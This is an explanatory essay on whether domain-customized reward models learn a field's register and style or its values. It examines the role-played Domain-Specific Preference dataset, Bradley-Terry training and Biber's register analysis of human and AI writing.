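# Are domain-specific human preferences mostly conventions of register and style?

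## The question and the terms it needs

A reward model is a program that scores text by how much people would like it. Developers train one on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train chatbots and other language models. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Most reward models represent the preferences of people in general. A domain-customized reward model is one that developers have trained further on the preferences of a particular field, community or setting, such as those of academics or business managers. Such a model may learn little more than its field's accepted ways of writing, although researchers often present these models as a way to fit AI to the diversity of human values.

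Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, published a dataset of answers that ChatGPT wrote on behalf of four fields. One prompt is a request to describe an armadillo in three sentences. The answer for academia begins "An armadillo is a small mammal native to the Americas" and goes on to the animal's shell, slowness and predators. The answer for entertainment begins "Well, an armadillo is like a walking tank" and goes on to how the animal curls into a ball and digs for food. Each answer counts as the better one in its own field's training data.

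From that comparison, a reward model might learn that academics like plain declarative sentences, or that they would rather read about predators than about digging. Nothing in the two answers suggests that academics and entertainers disagree about armadillos, or about anything that matters to either group. Yet Cheng and colleagues introduce their work by pointing to people's different religions, politics and cultures. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a report on building a language model for statistics, describes the same kind of lesson more modestly, saying that the model learned "domain-specific stylistic preferences unique to each field" from preference pairs in statistics and mathematics.

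### How a reward model works

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that somebody preferred. The model is usually a large language model with a small addition. Cheng and colleagues added a single linear layer to LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, the score r.

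To get from scores to choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, state it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

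Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the labels. For each pair, the training program computes a ranking loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people actually chose:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose a general model gives the walking-tank answer 2 points and the small-mammal answer 1. Under the academic label, the small-mammal answer is the preferred one, but the model gives it only a 27% probability of being preferred, so the loss is 1.31. Training changes the model's weights to raise the small-mammal answer's score relative to the other. Once that answer is a point ahead, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Under the entertainment label, the walking-tank answer is preferred, so the model would have ranked the two correctly from the start, and training would have widened the gap.

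The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model doesn't need to get the differences right, as long as it puts responses in the right order.

Nor does the score come with a reason. Imagine a toy model whose score is the sum of two parts:

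r = a × (academic wording) + b × (academic outlook)

Suppose also that every academic answer in the training data has both features and every other answer has neither. Each academic answer then scores a + b higher than the answer it is compared with. A model with a = 3 and b = 0 fits the labels as well as a model with a = 0 and b = 3, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a pair in which one answer has the wording without the outlook, or the outlook without the wording.

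Another problem with a single set of scores is that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Standard reward models still scored these pairs about as far apart as pairs on which everyone agreed. If the disagreement is between groups, one remedy is to train a separate model for each group.

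Cheng and colleagues do this in three stages. They start with a base language model and train it as a reward model on general preferences, such as which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. Then they continue training it on pairs from one field, with the same ranking loss. They include the general stage because preference data from a single field are scarce. On held-out pairs, the LLaMA-based models picked the field's own answer 83.1% of the time on average with the general stage and 77.9% without it, where guessing would give 50%.

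Perhaps more telling, the models in the same experiments that skipped the general stage and trained only on one field's preferences could barely tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one. They picked the more helpful answer 53 to 55% of the time and the less harmful answer 46 to 55% of the time. What they had learned about a field's answers was nearly unrelated to what people in general call helpful. This counts against the idea that each field's favourite is simply the better answer, but wording, coverage and values all remain possible explanations.

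The term "domain-specific reward" also covers other kinds of reward. In mathematics, as *PERM* (2026) explains in a survey of earlier work, the reward is just whether the final answer is correct, while emotional support has no such ground truth and some researchers train on large sets of preference pairs. *IronLLM* (2026), on compact language models for embodied systems, describes a separate reward signal for each specialist model, meant both to improve correctness and to match "complex domain-specific preferences". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers what a new group wants without retraining, using a few example choices and how long people took to make them. The question about style and values arises wherever the reward comes from preferences, but a field's taste has little effect on a reward based on correct answers.

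### Register, genre and style

Linguists have long studied accepted ways of writing and have a more careful vocabulary for them than machine learning researchers do. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats the terms in its title as three perspectives on a text.

The register perspective focuses on the features that are common in texts from a given situation of use, and on what those features are for. Conversation is full of "I", "we", "you" and questions, because people are talking directly to each other, often about their own lives. A news report has few of these, because its writer is not addressing anyone in particular. Both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions.

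Genre concerns the structure of a complete text. A letter, for example, begins and ends in set ways, and a research article has expected parts. A genre feature may occur only once in a text, often at the start or end. It is often conventional, whereas a register feature is functional.

Biber and Conrad treat style as a matter of aesthetic preference. Stylistic features are again common throughout a text, but they reflect the taste of a particular author or period, as when one novelist's prose differs from another's. In their chapter *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres*, Biber and Conrad (2012) leave out style on the ground that it varies independently of the situation.

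Biber and Conrad insist that register differences are not arbitrary, and that custom alone does not explain why people ask questions in conversation. If they are right, an academic who prefers the small-mammal answer may be choosing the wording that works better for someone looking up a fact. A reward model trained on that choice would still learn a preference about writing, but calling the preference "mere convention" would understate the reason for it.

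The other consequence is that a preference may belong to a situation rather than to a group of people, since registers go with situations and dialects go with groups of speakers. Cheng and colleagues use "customized preference" for both, defining it as one that relates to a subgroup of people or to a particular scenario. In their example, which concerns scenarios, someone who wants to know the "top valuable movies" may hope for an analysis of acting and cinematography at a film seminar, and for commercial figures at a business event. The person's values are presumably the same on both occasions, so a model that learned both preferences would have learned something useful about seminars and business events but nothing about a conflict between two kinds of people.

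Fields are also coarse categories. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of experimental medical articles. A reward model for "academia" covers a register at the broad end of this range, where the writing varies most.

Machine-learning papers use "style" for much more than Biber and Conrad do. In RM-Bench, a test for reward models that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes in detail, style means length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). The grading instructions in *Reward Auditor* (2025) tell the judge to ignore formatting, length and whether a response is formal, casual, friendly or academic, calling these "superficial differences". *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on "stylistic" profiles that combine levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence, and cites Biber's work on register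 variation as the basis for them. By the linguists' definitions, most of this is register, and some of it may serve a purpose for the reader. *Presentation* is a safer umbrella term for register, genre convention, length, layout and tone.

### Four things a preference can be about

A preference between two responses can be about presentation, content selection, quality, or values, and often about several of these together. Style and values therefore don't cover every preference. In the armadillo pair, one answer mentions predators and the other mentions digging, which is a difference in content selection rather than tone or principle.

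Content selection means which facts, aspects or topics a response covers, apart from how it words them or what it favours. The film example is one case, and Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide many more in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took questions from real users about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to address. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the answers that covered the points 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and gave the others 4.3 to 4.7. For addressing the user's own points, the scores were about 4.9 and 1.5. The answers therefore differed mainly in coverage, with a modest gap in quality.

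Ma and colleagues offer this as a contribution to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people with differing values instead of one average person. But in the example they discuss at length, the user has a problem at work and needs advice on talking to a supervisor, and the rejected answer turns to narrow technical matters instead. The trouble is that it answers a different question, not that it reflects someone else's values.

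Quality means that a response is correct, relevant and competent by a standard that the parties share. Two fields can agree that an arithmetic slip is a fault but differ over what counts as adequate evidence, and then they have no shared standard for judging the evidence. Even with a shared standard, people's labels can differ because errors are hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements by hand and found that errors played a part in 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

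A value difference is a disagreement about what is good, right or important that remains when wording, coverage and quality are equal. Zhang and colleagues give a pair of responses that comes close to isolating one. A user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejects the premise and says physical discipline is not acceptable, while the other starts listing ways. Rewording the responses would not make a reader who thinks hitting animals is wrong agree with one who does not. But the responses also differ in coverage, since the first withholds the content the user asked for. Refusing and hedging are among several borderline features of writing that a reader can take as a matter of manners or of principle.

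Some labels fall outside all four kinds because they record no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from "non-attitudes", where annotators have no real view and pick something because the task requires it, and from artifacts, which come from faults in the measurement. One sign of a non-attitude is that the same person chooses differently when asked again. A researcher who sorts every label into presentation, content, quality or values will therefore mistake some non-attitudes and artifacts for preferences.

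### Two ideal tests

In principle, two experiments would separate wording from values. The first holds the stance fixed and varies the register, for example by rewriting an academic answer as a talk-show host would deliver it while keeping every claim and the position the answer supports. If the academic reward model scores the rewrite lower than the original, the drop is due to presentation.

The second experiment holds the register fixed and varies the stance. For example, two answers might discuss whether box-office income is a good measure of a film's worth. They are written in the same sober prose, are equally long and competent, and go through the same considerations, but they come to opposite conclusions. If the academic model and the business model rank different answers higher, they have learned different positions on what makes a film worth something. In the toy formula, the first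 experiment measures a and the second measures b, and both may well be large in the same model.

Ma and colleagues ran a mild form of the first experiment. They had a language model rewrite every response in their benchmark with new vocabulary and syntax but the same meaning, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the preferences in their benchmark depend on content. It is weaker evidence about differences between fields, because the rewriting didn't change any answer's register. The rewriting also treated both responses in each pair alike, so the experiment couldn't show how a model would weigh scholarly wording against breezy wording.

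*EVALUESTEER* (2025) comes closer to the full design, measuring values separately from four dimensions of style: verbosity, readability, confidence and tone. Checks on its materials show how hard the two are to separate. The verbose responses averaged 217.9 words and the concise ones 49.1, and an answer is unlikely to keep all its content after losing three quarters of its words. Confidence is even harder to separate from content. The low-confidence responses contained hedging words at more than twenty times the rate of the high-confidence ones, and hedging weakens the claim being made.

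Even if someone solved these problems, there would be no common unit for changes of register and stance. Within one model, the score gaps from the two experiments are comparable, since each corresponds to a probability, but nobody knows how large a change of register should count as equal to a given change of stance. Whichever is changed more will therefore look decisive, such as stance when a moral verdict is reversed and only a comma is corrected, or register when the whole answer becomes a limerick and only one adverb is softened.

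### What "mostly" could mean

Whether field preferences are *mostly* presentation depends, then, on what one is counting, and there are at least three candidates.

One measure is the share of choices that presentation can predict. Ma and colleagues measured something like this when they checked their benchmark for shortcuts. They trained one simple classifier only on the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", and another on features such as sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers got 61 to 65% of the pairs right. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers cannot be reliably told apart by style. A sceptic could reply that 65% is more than halfway from chance to the 75.9% that the best reward model reached without information about the user. That comparison is loose, because the classifiers had trained on pairs from the benchmark itself and the reward models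 had not. Nor does predicting choices from style show that style caused them, since sentence length may go along with the content that people actually chose for.

Another measure is the share of disagreement between groups that register and style account for. This measure leaves out anything that both groups like, however strongly they like it. In the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, verbosity played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and format in 20% and 32%, though each case could have several causes. Presentation was therefore a leading source of disagreement, but between individual annotators rather than groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), on modelling annotator disagreement, distinguishes individual from group variation and systematic from random variation. A claim about fields requires systematic differences between them.

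The remaining candidate is what decides the preference when cues conflict. In the Hard part of RM-Bench, the correct response is always shorter or plainer than the incorrect one. A reward model that relies on length and Markdown does badly there, but does well on the Easy part, where those cues favor the correct response. *BiasReducer* (2026) calls this a style-quality conflict. It adds a style-preference conflict, using pairs from real human preferences in which the rejected response is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and has at least as much Markdown. A model that follows style picks the incorrect response in the first kind of conflict and the response people rejected, for whatever reason, in the second. Neither test isolates a third kind, in which a field's register conflicts with its values.

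The three counts can give completely different results. Suppose lawyers and journalists each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. In 95 pairs, the two answers take the same position, and both professions choose the plainer one. In the other five, the answers take opposite positions, and the plainer answer takes the one the lawyers hold. The lawyers choose it, and the journalists choose the other. The rule "pick the plainer answer" predicts 195 of the 200 choices, or 97.5%, but it explains none of the five disagreements between the professions, which are all about the position. In those five pairs, the journalists had to choose between the wording they like and the position they hold, and they chose the position every time.

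## How one domain-preference dataset was built

The journalists in that example show what they value through their choices in five pairs where the wording they like conflicts with the position they hold. The Domain-Specific Preference dataset (DSP), the source of the armadillo answers, has no such conflicts or choices. Cheng and colleagues released it in 2023, and other researchers were still training reward models on it in 2026.

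Cheng and colleagues appeal to differences of religion, politics and culture, but they did not collect preferences from any such groups. They explain that human annotation is expensive and that gathering it from different sorts of people would be harder still. So they chose four "application domains" (academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art) and had ChatGPT stand in for the people who work in them.

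### From question to label

The questions come from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model. Cheng and colleagues picked 13,000 that needed no accompanying text. Judging by the eight they print, these are ordinary requests, such as a headline for a scholarship programme, a comparison of a cat to a computer, or two effects of climate change. None of the eight requires an opinion on a contested issue.

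ChatGPT answered each question four times, each time under a different system prompt, a standing instruction that sets a chatbot's role. The roles were a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. The original Alpaca answer stayed in the dataset as a fifth, labeled "Normal".

The preference labels depend on the field. In the academic data, the researcher's answer ranks above the manager's, the poet's, the host's and the Normal one. In the business data, the manager's answer ranks above the other four, and so on. This gives four pairs per question and about 52,000 pairs per field, with 5% set aside for testing. In the code repository for the dataset, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, a single command turns the answers into scored pairs, and the user specifies which field's answers should rank higher.

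No academic judged the researcher's armadillo answer to be the better one, and ChatGPT wrote the answers but never compared them. The label records only which prompt an answer came from, so the talk-show host's answer is labeled as preferred for entertainment even if its joke falls flat.

### Four ways of speaking

The prompts mostly prescribe a manner of speaking. The researcher speaks "rationally, logically, and rigorously", the manager's style is "decisive and passionate", the poet's carries "the artistic beauty of literature", and the host uses "humor to ridicule life". Each prompt ends with three example sentences. One of the host's is the joke "What is a room with no walls? A mushroom", while the researcher's examples read like lines from abstracts.

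A few phrases describe more than manner. The manager is "brave in the face of challenges", though it is hard to see how courage would change a description of an armadillo. The poet has "a persistent pursuit of beauty", which is close to a value. No prompt specifies what the researcher should count as good evidence, or whether the manager should value profit over staff.

ChatGPT sometimes stated its assigned role in its answers. One answer about climate change begins "As a poet, let me describe the effects". *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that reuses the dataset, prints an answer about job hunting that begins "As an experienced researcher, I would say". The words "experienced researcher" come from the system prompt. A reward model can learn to favor this phrase without learning anything about academic life.

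The averages that Cheng and colleagues report for each field's answers show a difference in difficulty more than in length:

| Field | Words | Sentences | Flesch Reading Ease | Gunning Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 145.3 | 6.20 | 51.3 | 12.6 |
| Business | 137.5 | 5.99 | 53.1 | 12.3 |
| Entertainment | 143.9 | 7.04 | 64.7 | 10.4 |
| Literature and art | 143.8 | 6.43 | 60.8 | 11.6 |

The Flesch score subtracts points for long sentences and for words with many syllables, so a higher score means an easier text. The paper's appendix mistakenly states that higher scores indicate a more advanced reading level. Its conclusion that entertainment texts are the easiest to read and academic texts the hardest is still correct, and the Gunning Fog index, on which a higher score means a harder text, puts the four fields in the same order.

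The average lengths are within eight words of each other, so word count would do little to help a reward model tell the four roles apart. However, the table omits the Normal answers. In the printed samples on climate change and the American economy, the Normal answer is by far the shortest, and a quarter of each field's pairs compare the field's answer with a Normal one.

Political leanings would be most likely to show in the sample answers about the American economy. The researcher describes "relatively minimal government intervention", while the manager writes that the government "plays a significant role". The host compares the economy to a sandwich, and only the poet brings up income inequality. ChatGPT probably produced four slightly different summaries of the same textbook facts, though a determined reader could find political leanings in them, but not the ones most people would expect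 of professors and managers.

Other samples have hardly any distinctive voice. When the prompt asks for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", the researcher's sentence is about exploring new places with friends, and the manager's is about time with family and close friends. The academic label marks the researcher's sentence as better.

### Three stages of training

The three training stages started from either LLaMA-7B or Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained further on the Alpaca answers. The second, general stage mainly used about 91,000 pairs in which annotators had marked the more helpful or less harmful response. Human choices entered the process only at this stage. In the third stage, a copy of the general model was trained on one field's pairs for a single pass.

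With LLaMA as the base and the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in the second stage, the finished models picked their own field's answer in 80.9% of test pairs for academia, 78.2% for business, 88.3% for entertainment and 84.9% for literature and art. The showiest styles, those of entertainment and of literature and art, were the easiest to learn. The models mostly kept their general skills. For example, the business model's accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell only from 73.0% to 70.3%.

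In addition to the models for the four fields, Cheng and colleagues trained a fifth model to prefer the Normal answers. An appendix table lists its accuracy as 92.1%, the highest in this set of experiments. An older model wrote the Normal answers without playing a role, so they don't represent the preferences of any community.

The Normal model also became worse at judging quality. The general model it started from got 90.8% right on GPT-4-LLM, a set of machine-written answers that GPT-4 had graded, but the Normal model got 33.1%, well below chance. This is probably because it had learned to favour short, plain answers over fuller ones, regardless of quality.

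### What a voice detector would score

Imagine a program that knows nothing about academics and can only tell whether a text sounds like the researcher in the prompt. In every academic pair, exactly one answer came from that prompt, and that answer has the "preferred" label. Whenever the program recognises the voice, it gets the pair right. When it hears no difference, it guesses, and is right half the time. If it recognises the voice in a share s of the pairs, then

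accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

It would have to recognise the researcher in 62% of pairs to match the academic reward model's 80.9%. The corresponding shares are 56% for business, 70% for literature and art, and 77% for entertainment. These shares are not demanding, because ChatGPT had explicit instructions to adopt these voices.

Training could easily produce such a detector. The ranking loss falls as soon as the score rises with the voice. After that, each pair changes the model's weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. When the right answer leads by three points, that probability is only 5%, so a pair already decided by voice does little to teach the model anything deeper. Training also never systematically penalizes the shortcut, because the dataset has no pairs in which the manager's answer is in the researcher's voice.

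This doesn't prove that the reward models learned to detect voice. The same arithmetic would apply to a program that recognises topics, such as the researcher's predators or the host's digging, or one that recognises values, if ChatGPT gave the characters any values. LLaMA-7B can represent voice, topics and values, and an accuracy figure shows only how often a model chose correctly, not which cue it used.

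How far a model relies on style also depends on its size and training. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of training preference models at increasing scale, compared the models' predictions with stylistic features such as length and Markdown. The predictions followed style more closely than people's choices did, but the connection tended to weaken with more data and larger models. People's choices sometimes go against style, so training on them can reduce a model's reliance on it. DSP's labels don't provide this correction where style means the voice of the role.

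### A simulation and its later uses

Cheng and colleagues have a good answer to much of this criticism. They call DSP a "simulation dataset", and their conclusion describes the study as "a prior simulation". They wanted to know how to teach a reward model a special preference without spoiling its general ones. Any preference that differs systematically from the general one serves that purpose, whether it is a taste for verse or a moral conviction. Their example of the film seminar and the business event also concerns content selection rather than values, and a reward model that learned such a preference would still be useful.

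This reply succeeds as a defence of the training method but is weaker as a defence of the data. The prompts don't tell the manager to discuss revenue or the researcher to discuss method, so any difference in what their answers cover is a by-product of the role. Cheng and colleagues also write that the four domains "represent tendencies from particular groups of people", but one chatbot playing four roles is poor evidence of that. The design also doesn't contrast any two of the religions, politics or cultures mentioned in the introduction.

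In one of several later uses of the dataset, *BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) studied it alongside a second collection of preferences. The paper classed DSP's preferences as "domains" and the second collection's contrasts, such as friendly against unfriendly and concise against detailed, as "style". The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, Phi-3-mini, on each preference in turn. Training on the literature preference markedly lowered the model's score on a set of science questions, while training on the academic preference lowered it less. So even if the literature preference is only a matter of voice, training on it can affect how accurately a model answers questions.

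In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) kept 100 of the questions and discarded the rest of the design. They generated 20 new answers to each question and had GPT-4o-mini choose among them in the role of three users.

Zhao and colleagues accurately call the DSP answers "stylistically different", but they then treat each style as the preference of a separate group of people. They invented 500 users, of whom 60% prefer the academic answers, 25% the business answers, and 5% each the entertainment, literature and Normal answers. They call the last three groups minorities and aim to treat them more fairly. A standard reward model trained on everyone's pairs was right on 78.8% of the majority's pairs and 31.5% of the minorities'. The second figure is below chance because one score can't rank the same two answers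 both ways, and the majority had more pairs. The new method raised the minorities' figure to 74.5% and left the majority's at 78.7%. It may well work for real groups, but the minorities in this test include 25 invented users whose only known trait is that they prefer the answers Alpaca already had.

Language models or reward models also supply the preferences in several newer datasets. In *PersonalLLM* (2024), each user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. In *FaST* (2025), GPT-4o plays eight users who choose among answers of varying complexity, verbosity and tone. *RMGAP* deals with register more openly. Language models wrote four answers in different styles and then, for each answer, a request that it suits best. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request about a safety workshop for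 teenagers, so the preference at least has a reason behind it. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70.0% of these pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead introduces a dataset of real choices, with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

### The missing baseline

An inexpensive way to test how much register matters in DSP would be to train a simple classifier on the same pairs using only register features, such as sentence length and the rates of pronouns, contractions and function words, with every topic word removed. If this classifier picked the researcher's answer 80% of the time, register alone would be enough to reach the published score. If it did so only 60% of the time, the reward model would probably be using something more. Nobody appears to have published such a baseline for DSP.

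The closest evidence comes from another dataset, EmoPrefer, in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Style over Substance*. One of their predictors used only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them, and it scored 65.8 out of 100 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy. Judge models with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on the descriptions with or without the video, mostly scored about 67.

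A judge can infer those names from the prose. A classifier using word frequencies identified which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that when the annotator had chosen against the model that usually wins, the trained judges still chose that model 63 to 80% of the time. They note that this could happen even if human preferences aren't stylistic. Their result shows that a judge can reach the current scores without checking either description against the video.

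In DSP, the source of an answer always determines the label, whereas in EmoPrefer, choosing the model that usually wins matches the human label in 66% of pairs. The DSP reward models scored only 78 to 88%, so they evidently could not always identify the source. Answers from one chatbot in four roles are presumably harder to tell apart than answers from seven different models.

A register baseline would also need a control for length. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared sentences that only models picked from a document with sentences that only readers picked. Once length and position in the document were equal, none of the eleven surface features reliably separated the two groups. Without those controls, models seemed to like an encyclopedic register, but the sentences they picked were also about 20 characters longer, which left more room for commas and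 capital letters.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) gives some idea of what such a baseline might find. Its classifiers modelled each person's choices using only features of the text. The resulting profiles fell into two clusters, with general readers mostly in one and critics and other experts mostly in the other.

Even a very accurate register baseline would show only that voice is enough to predict the labels. Yang and colleagues could also see what their judges relied on, because EmoPrefer's annotators sometimes chose against the usual winner. DSP has no labels that go against the source, so testing what its reward models rely on would require new answers, such as one that gives the researcher's facts about armadillos in the talk-show host's voice.

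## Measuring register in human and AI writing

A classifier that works from register alone needs numerical measures of register. Readability formulas such as the Flesch score provide very few, since they use only word and sentence length. Corpus linguists have a much more detailed method called multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. It uses dozens of small grammatical choices to place a text on several scales, such as how conversational or how narrative it is.

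### From counts to dimensions

Biber started with 67 lexical and grammatical features, including contractions, second-person pronouns, past-tense verbs, prepositions, passives that don't name who acted, and "private" verbs such as "think" and "feel". A tagging program analyzes the grammar of each sentence and counts the features. The analyst reports most counts per 1,000 words so that texts of different lengths can be compared.

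Some features are correlated. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have more uses of "you" and more private verbs, but fewer nouns and prepositions. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a small number of underlying factors that could account for such correlations. It gives each feature a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the feature follows the factor and in which direction. Biber applied it to texts in 23 registers and obtained six main factors, which he called dimensions.

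The statistics only group features that occur together, and a linguist has to work out what each group is for. Contractions, private verbs and "you" suit conversation, where people have no time to plan their sentences. Nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives before nouns pack a lot of information into little space. Biber therefore called this dimension "involved versus informational production". Argamon (2019) points out in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* that later studies of other corpora found the same factors, so they are probably not an accident of the texts Biber chose.

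| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Some features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "you", private verbs |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with "which" or "who", nominalizations |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | Infinitives, "if" clauses, "must" and "will" |
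| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "however" |
| 6 | Information added on the fly | Tightly integrated information | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" |

To score a new text, the analyst first standardizes each rate against a reference corpus:

z = (rate in the text − average rate in the corpus) / standard deviation in the corpus

Without standardization, nouns would outweigh contractions simply because they are far more frequent in English. The score on a dimension is the sum of the z values for the features on its positive side, minus the sum for those on its negative side. Biber's procedure weights every feature on a dimension equally. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that weights each feature by its loading.

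### The same advice in two registers

Suppose two answers give the same advice about sleeping badly. One is chatty, with sentences like "I think you'll sleep better if you don't have coffee after lunch," and the other is academic, with sentences like "Avoidance of afternoon caffeine consumption is recommended for an improvement in sleep quality." The table shows their scores on the first dimension, based on five of that dimension's features. All the numbers are invented, and the rates are per 1,000 words.

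| Feature | Corpus average (standard deviation) | Chatty answer | Academic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | 18 (10) | 33, z = +1.5 | 8, z = −1.0 |
| Contractions | 15 (15) | 45, z = +2.0 | 0, z = −1.0 |
| Second-person pronouns | 10 (10) | 30, z = +2.0 | 5, z = −0.5 |
| Nouns | 180 (40) | 140, z = −1.0 | 260, z = +2.0 |
| Prepositions | 110 (20) | 90, z = −1.0 | 140, z = +1.5 |

The first three features belong to the involved side and the last two to the informational side, so:

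chatty score = (1.5 + 2.0 + 2.0) − (−1.0 − 1.0) = 7.5

academic score = (−1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5) − (2.0 + 1.5) = −6.0

The answers score 13.5 points apart, although they give the same advice. If the academic answer recommended "maintenance" of afternoon caffeine consumption instead of "avoidance", it would give the opposite advice and still score −6.0. The score is useful here because it doesn't depend on the advice. If it predicts which answer people choose, their choices can be explained without reference to what the answers recommend.

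### The register of AI text

Many preference pairs consist of two AI-written answers, so people can only choose among the registers that AI systems write in. These registers are distinctive, even when the systems are told to imitate someone else.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) started with 12,000 English texts of six kinds, from academic articles to podcast transcripts. They gave six language models about the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They excluded texts for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, then compared the models' continuations of the remaining 8,290 with what the human authors had written next.

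GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as people did. These differences are 1.38 and 1.23 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and anything above 0.8 is usually considered large. But GPT-4o used agentless passives only about half as often as people did.

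Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier on the feature rates alone to identify which of seven sources produced each text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and it mostly erred by confusing two sizes of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of the AI texts for human writing.

Newer models' writing can still be distinguished from human writing by its register. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and three models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). A classifier using Biber's features told their text apart from student reports and expert articles with 99.46% accuracy. This figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the models were continuing scientific papers from many fields while the students were all analysing one of four datasets, so the subject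 and the task differed along with the author.

### Where the accent comes from

The distinctive register seems to arise late in training. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to answer questions and follow requests, often with a reward model. Reinhart and colleagues compared both kinds of Llama 3 model and found that the base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions had the noun-heavy, dense style of GPT-4o.

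Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, reached a similar result with 16 models. They too had models continue human texts, in British English and in Czech. For Czech, they used a separate set of eight dimensions built from 137 features. They also compared the first and second parts of each human text. In English, the second part scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension, so some drift toward informational prose is normal. To allow for this, they divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts.

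Most models shifted English texts toward the informational side and toward explicit reference. They reproduced narrative easily. The base version of Llama 3.1 imitated human texts best overall, with a shift comparable to the difference between two parts of a human text. The old OpenAI base model davinci-002 did very well on explicit reference, where most of the others failed.

In Czech, no model did nearly as well. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift of almost 40 on this scale, which the worst models in English barely exceeded. But standard errors shrink as a corpus grows, so the gap between the languages may partly reflect the sizes of the two corpora. For the same reason, these numbers can't be compared with Reinhart and colleagues' effect sizes. The Czech results also provide little evidence about instruction tuning, because most base models failed to write coherent Czech.

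Reinhart and colleagues mention people's preferences and differences in the tasks used for tuning as possible reasons the models write this way, but developers don't publish enough about the process to decide between them. Comparing a base model with a finished one can't isolate the effect of preferences, because it covers all the training in between, including training on example answers, which involves no preferences.

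The size of the change also depends on genre. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in chat mode with a text-completion version, though that version had also received some preference training. On the first two dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction and little in journalism and academic prose. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the corpora behind the benchmark, therefore rejects the idea of a single "AI language".

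System prompts can also change a model's register. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023, its writing was more similar to GPT-4's than to its own under a short prompt. The four "fields" in the DSP dataset are four system prompts to ChatGPT, so large differences in register between them would not be surprising.

### Writing without a sample to copy

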